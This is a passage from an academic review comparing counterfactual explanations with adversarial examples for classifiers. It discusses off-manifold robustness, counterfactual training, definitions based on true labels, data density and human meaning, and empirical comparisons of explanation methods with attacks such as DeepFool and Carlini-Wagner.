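On the digits, training against strong attacks reduced implausibility by 6% at the boundary and by 43% beyond it. On California Housing, it reduced implausibility by 29% at the boundary but increased it by 17% beyond. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs the network scores as most typical away from the real data. The search may also have contributed, since even the standard network's counterfactuals became less plausible as the search continued, and Altmeyer and colleagues had noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots. Senthilkumar tested only one small type of network on each dataset.

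### Why robustness makes gradients readable

Srinivas and colleagues explain readable gradients by off-manifold robustness, meaning that a classifier responds much less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. They measure this by adding random noise to an input and comparing the average squared change in output caused by the off-manifold part of the noise with the average caused by all of the noise.

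For very small noise, the change in output is approximately the gradient multiplied by the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the two averages are σ²‖∇f_off‖² and σ²‖∇f‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Their ratio is

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A small ratio therefore means both that the classifier is robust off the manifold and that its gradient lies nearly along it. For the toy classifier, which has equal slopes in 101 directions of which only s matters, the ratio is 100/101, or 99%. Setting the 100 idle weights to zero would reduce it to zero.

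This equivalence does not explain why training against attacks in all directions should flatten mainly the off-manifold ones. Srinivas and colleagues give an argument using a simpler form of robust training, which adds a penalty on the squared gradient. The penalty splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

The classifier needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing that slope eventually lowers accuracy. The slope off the manifold falls first because reducing it doesn't worsen the fit to the training data.

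Their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs fit this argument. They trained networks with several robust training methods at many strengths, and compared the networks' gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model's density rises fastest. As robust training got stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while their sensitivity to changes along it hardly changed. The gradients most resembled the diffusion model's at an intermediate strength. Beyond that, the networks also lost sensitivity along the manifold, accuracy fell steeply, and the resemblance declined.

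Too much robustness may explain the California Housing result. Each house has only eight features, so there are probably few useless directions to flatten, and strong adversarial training lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points, compared with about one on the digits. But Srinivas and colleagues studied only images, and they acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

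They also show that a realistic change can be irrelevant to the label. In pictures of cats and dogs, different backgrounds are all realistic, but the best possible classifier ignores them if they carry no information about the animal. Its gradient therefore lies only along realistic directions that are relevant to the class. A density condition alone would allow the background to change, but a search that follows this gradient would not change it.

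### Training for realistic explanations

More recent work combines classification with learning what the data look like. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varied the balance between classification and generation in training joint energy models, and found that a mixture of the two matched human perception best. On judgements of how glossy a surface looks, a model trained only to classify did better than one trained only to generate, and adding a small amount of generative training to the classifier improved the results further.

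*Counterfactual Training* applies the same idea to explanations. During training, it searches for counterfactuals of the current model, then adjusts the model to assign lower energy to real members of the target class and higher energy to the counterfactuals. If the model has learned an unrealistic representation of a class, its counterfactuals are unrealistic too, and raising their energy makes the next search less likely to return them. The method also trains the model to correctly label the barely altered inputs from early in the search, as in adversarial training.

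It reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real members of the target class by 16% across nine datasets, compared with a conventionally trained network. The reduction was about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets, 6% on handwritten digits and negligible on the income data. Resistance to attacks improved on all the real datasets. But removing the easy, unrealistic ways to cross the boundary also made the search fail more often. The success rate for reaching the target label fell from 99% to 68% on the income data and from 100% to 72% on one of the credit datasets.

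In the experiments, training on counterfactuals from ECCCo generally improved plausibility most, while those from REVISE regularly gave smaller improvements and were more likely to make plausibility worse. One would expect this if REVISE's realism comes largely from its autoencoder, because its counterfactuals would then hide the classifier's mistakes and leave training little to correct.

Retraining does not help someone who has to explain a decision that a classifier has already made. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses a generative model to produce the images and separate, adversarially trained networks to measure how different two images look. The results may look more natural, but their realism again comes from models other than the classifier.

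## What other properties could separate the two?

If data density separates the two, a realistic image that the classifier mislabels is a counterfactual explanation, and a rare applicant whom it labels correctly is an adversarial example. Both results conflict with ordinary usage, in which an adversarial example is an input the classifier gets wrong. Freiesleben bases a definition on that usage.

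### Whether the new label is wrong

Freiesleben starts with any input x′ that gets a different label from the original x, which he calls an alternative to x. He then defines two kinds of alternative:

- **Counterfactual:** no other alternative is closer to x.
- **Adversarial:** it lies within a chosen distance of x, and the classifier's label for it differs from its true label.

A counterfactual becomes a counterfactual explanation when someone presents it in a form that people can understand.

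An input can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. In the toy data, the nearest alternative to the centre of the first class lowers each of the 101 coordinates by about 0.0099. Since s is still 0.99, this input belongs to the first class, but the classifier mislabels it. It is a counterfactual because it is the nearest alternative, and an adversarial example because it is misclassified. The input at s = −0.6, which a density condition selected as the counterfactual, is neither, because the classifier labels it correctly and it is 16 times as far away as the nearest alternative.

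Freiesleben uses the imaginary perfect classifier from the first section, which has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, to argue that the two concepts differ. If they were the same thing under different names, a classifier could not have one without the other.

This refutes the claim that the two are identical, but it does not show that the true label separates them, because it depends on the assumption that fooling a classifier means making it err. Under Vaeth and colleagues' definitions, even the perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, such as the toy input at s = −2, which is rare but correctly labelled. Freiesleben's better argument is that an attacker cannot exploit a correctly classified input. In his example, the postal service pays €5 only when a letter goes to the wrong address.

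He requires counterfactuals to be as close as possible because people could draw false conclusions from more distant ones. Suppose a woman would get a loan if her salary were €5,000 higher. A slightly more distant alternative includes the same raise but also changes her gender to male. The bank's system would approve that applicant too, so she might conclude that her gender had counted against her when it made no difference. The changes in a more distant alternative are enough for approval, but some of them may be unnecessary.

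Freiesleben considers this condition less important than misclassification, since a slightly more distant alternative may still explain something. It also excludes most of the realistic counterfactuals in the earlier sections, which give up some closeness to gain density. And it does not guarantee a single answer, because several equally close alternatives can suggest incompatible explanations.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) drop the condition in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*. They study recourse, which is advice on how a person could get a better decision. They count any alternative within the chosen distance as recourse, and call it adversarial if the new label is wrong and non-adversarial if it is right. This division is cleaner than Freiesleben's because no input with a true label can be on both sides.

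### Where the true label comes from

Some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree about them or because they are too unrealistic to judge. Under Freiesleben's definition, such inputs cannot be adversarial. This makes sense for a digit halfway between a four and a nine, where neither answer is an error, but less sense for a meaningless scribble that a network confidently classifies as a five. One could make "not a digit" the scribble's true label, but then any answer from a classifier limited to the ten digits would be wrong.

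The problem is worse for the decisions that people most want explained. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank or a court acts on a classifier's output, the output determines the decision, and no independent fact shows whether it was correct. Repayment could serve as the true label for a loan, but nobody can observe whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid.

Leemann and colleagues answer this by describing a bank where human experts make the final decision and can overrule the model. They argue that this is more realistic, since European law restricts fully automated decisions. The experts' decision serves as the true label. An applicant who follows advice that changes only the model's decision still doesn't get the loan, so it matters directly to her whether the advice is adversarial.

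They tested this on four datasets, covering law school admissions, two kinds of credit and reoffending. Lacking real experts, they simulated a panel with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which used only some of the features and gave each case the majority label among the five most similar held-out cases. They then trained a small neural network on the panel's labels and applied three recourse methods and three standard attacks to it. If a change altered the network's label but not the panel's, they enlarged the change by 10% at a time, up to five times, as an applicant might save a little more before reapplying.

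The attacks often changed the panel's decision too. DiCE, a recourse method, and PGD, an attack, usually did best. Two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, often did better than Wachter and colleagues' search, which was designed to produce explanations. The attacks generally made larger changes to the input, which probably helped them cross the panel's decision boundary as well as the network's.

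The model mattered more than the choice of distance function. When Leemann and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the accuracy of simple linear models fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but more of the recourse became adversarial. Adversarial training made recourse clearly less adversarial on the admissions data and helped less elsewhere. Both results fit Freiesleben's argument, since a classifier that makes fewer errors has fewer adversarial examples. However, the simulated panel labels every input, however strange, so the experiment avoids the problem of missing labels.

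Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead. An adversarial example would then be a small change to causally irrelevant features that wrongly affects the prediction. The two extra pets on the loan application fit this description. The idea is harder to apply to images, since it makes little sense to ask what a single pixel causes.

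### Whether people can understand the change

Browne and Swift conclude that explanations differ from attacks in whether the changed numbers mean anything to people, since the calculation is the same for incomes and pixel values. "If your income had been £45,000" explains a refusal because people know what income is, but the redness of one pixel does not explain why a network labelled a picture "building". A meaningful change need not be fair. For example, a counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race explains the decision and also gives a reason to reject it.

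Browne and Swift reach this view after rejecting both of Wachter and colleagues' explanations for why attacks on images don't explain anything. The first was that attackers use distance functions that spread a change over many variables. Browne and Swift reply with one-pixel attacks. In an experiment by Su and colleagues, changing a single pixel was enough to make a network mislabel most images. Such a change is visible and affects very few variables, yet it explains nothing. So a suitable distance function doesn't guarantee an explanation, although it can help, as it did with the law students' grades.

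The second proposed difference was that adversarial images do not come from a "possible world". But researchers have printed such images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the photographs still fooled the network. Browne and Swift argue that an image someone can print and photograph is clearly possible.

This objection is weaker against data fidelity, which requires an input to be probable, not just possible. Browne and Swift accept that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. But printed attacks expose a gap in the density definition. If fraudsters posted thousands of doctored envelopes, those envelopes would be real inputs. The density around them would rise, and they could eventually count as counterfactual explanations while still fooling the classifier. To prevent this, "real data" has to mean data collected without attackers.

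Freiesleben agrees that the difference involves meaning, but denies that the type of input can define it. Researchers have built adversarial examples for tables of meaningful features, for instance by asking experts which features are irrelevant and changing those. Others have produced useful counterfactuals for images, even though single pixels mean nothing.

His reply works against a rule that sorts examples by the type of data, but not against a rule based on whether people can understand the particular change. Adding glasses to a face is a meaningful change even though it alters thousands of meaningless pixels. Browne and Swift allow for this when they imagine an explanation that uses a network's internal features, for example that the picture would have been classified as a "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. The main obstacle, which they also describe, is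 that many neurons have no clear meaning. For example, researchers found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

The extra pets are a harder case. Anyone can understand that change, so it counts as an explanation by the standard of human meaning, but it is also a way to cheat. That standard can therefore separate changes that explain from changes that don't, but it cannot identify attacks.

Two related proposals have similar problems. *Counterfactual Training* follows the older view that an adversarial change is one people cannot perceive. But some attacks are easy to see, such as a printed sticker that makes image software report a toaster. Other researchers distinguish the two by purpose, because an explanation points out the change while an attack hides it. Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on the user's intent. An applicant can use an explanation to deceive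 a bank, and an engineer can use an attack to understand a model.

### When attacks and explanations return the same input

Pawelczyk and colleagues compare specific methods instead of concepts. The table gives the exact conditions under which the two pairs of methods from the first section match on linear classifiers, and adds a third pair. As before, w lists the classifier's weights, s is the target score and λ is the weight on distance. The required change in score is m = s − f(x), and c is the weight on the prediction loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

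| Explanation method | Attack | Conditions for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | Carlini and Wagner | λ shrinks to zero and c = m/‖w‖² |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | DeepFool | λ shrinks to zero and s = 0, the decision boundary |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | Same generative model, and no features that the search must leave unchanged |

C-CHVAE and NAE both search the latent codes of a generative model, the first for counterfactuals and the second for "natural adversarial examples". Under the conditions in the last row, they solve the same problem. They can still return different inputs because both sample codes at random, but Pawelczyk and colleagues limit how different these can be:

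‖x_C − x_NAE‖ ≤ L · (r_C + r_NAE)

The left side is the distance between the two results. On the right side, r_C and r_NAE are the distances the two searches moved from the original's latent code, and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch any distance. Both searches start from the same code, so their final codes are at most r_C + r_NAE apart, and the generator multiplies that gap by at most L. If the searches moved 0.3 and 0.5 and L is 2, the results differ by at most 1.6.

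They checked their bounds on data about income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and German credit applications, and found no violations. They also measured whether two methods rank the features in the same order by how much each method changes them. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages for neural networks.

| Attack | Wachter and colleagues, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Wachter and colleagues, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
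|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The methods' results differed more by whether they used a generative model than by whether they were attacks or explanation methods. C-CHVAE, an explanation method, agreed almost perfectly with NAE, an attack, but much less with the attacks that search the input space directly. This gives some support to a distinction based on realism, since the generative model is meant to keep the examples realistic. However, C-CHVAE and NAE agreed partly because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both the same decoder.

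These results rule out defining an adversarial example as whatever an attack returns, since an explanation method may return the same input, but they do not show that the concepts are the same. An altered loan application that both methods return may still be common or rare among real applications, and an expert may or may not agree with its new label. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are "tricking their own models". By Freiesleben's definition, they are doing so only if the new label is wrong, which Pawelczyk and colleagues did not measure.

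### Whether the explanation is connected to a real case

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose a condition that requires neither a density estimate nor a true label for the altered input. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly gives the same label. This is meant to avoid, for example, giving a doctor an explanation based on a region where no medical case supports the classifier's answer.

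Their test approximates the path by a chain of short steps:

1. Around the case to be explained, draw a ball that just reaches the nearest correctly classified example with another label.
2. Fill the ball with random points and label them with the classifier.
3. Group the points that have the new label, linking any two that are close enough together.
4. Check whether each group links up with a correctly classified training example. If one does not, sample farther out until it does or until it stops growing.

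A group that never links up is an isolated region, and its counterfactuals are unjustified. Laugel and colleagues applied the test to random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to one support vector machine, which has a smoother boundary. They then ran three counterfactual methods on the risky cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and classifier | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified | Justified results in risky cases, by method |
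|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial crescents, random forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

The lowest share of justified results was 63%, on a small dataset of iris flowers. So isolated regions are common, but on the house price and reoffending data the methods usually avoided them even in risky cases. Methods that moved farther from the original tended to do better, which suggests that connection to real cases, like density, requires a somewhat larger change.

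The condition would identify adversarial examples if they sat in isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues first suggested. It fails if adversarial examples fill broad regions that also contain real data, as Goodfellow and colleagues and Tanay and Griffin argue. It fails for the toy classifier because the boundary is flat, so a straight line can join any two inputs on the same side without crossing it. The input that fools the classifier after a step of 0.101 is therefore connected to every real member of the second class. The same is true for any linear classifier with two classes, however vulnerable it is.

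Laugel and colleagues report that their ongoing experiments suggest adversarial examples do satisfy the condition. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) presents the same condition as a safeguard against artefacts of the classifier, which better describes what it does. It can detect an explanation that no training case supports, but an input that satisfies it may still be adversarial.

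### Five cases compared

The table applies data fidelity, the true label and human meaning to five altered inputs. Each is close to its original and gets a new label from the classifier. The verdicts under data fidelity are based on the assumption that the true density is known. The verdict "counterfactual" under the true label is based on the assumption that no closer input changes the label. The verdict "adversarial" under human meaning means only that people cannot make sense of the change.

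| Altered input | Data fidelity | True label | Human meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise: a photograph looks unchanged but becomes an "ostrich" | Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial |
| Realistic misclassified image: a face still smiles but becomes "not smiling" | Counterfactual | Adversarial | Counterfactual if people can name what changed, otherwise adversarial |
| Realistic change of class: a six loses a stroke and becomes a "five" | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
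| Rare but correctly classified: an unusual, creditworthy applicant gets the loan | Adversarial | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| No true label: a digit is halfway between a four and a nine | Adversarial if such digits are rare, otherwise counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual if people can see which stroke changed, otherwise adversarial |

The three criteria lead to the same answers for pixel noise and for a realistic change of class, the standard illustrations of the two concepts. Data fidelity and the true label lead to opposite answers for the smiling face, because data fidelity depends on whether such a face is common, while the true label criterion depends on whether the classifier is right about it. They also lead to different answers for the rare applicant. In that case, a security team would find no error to fix, and the applicant would have a useful explanation.
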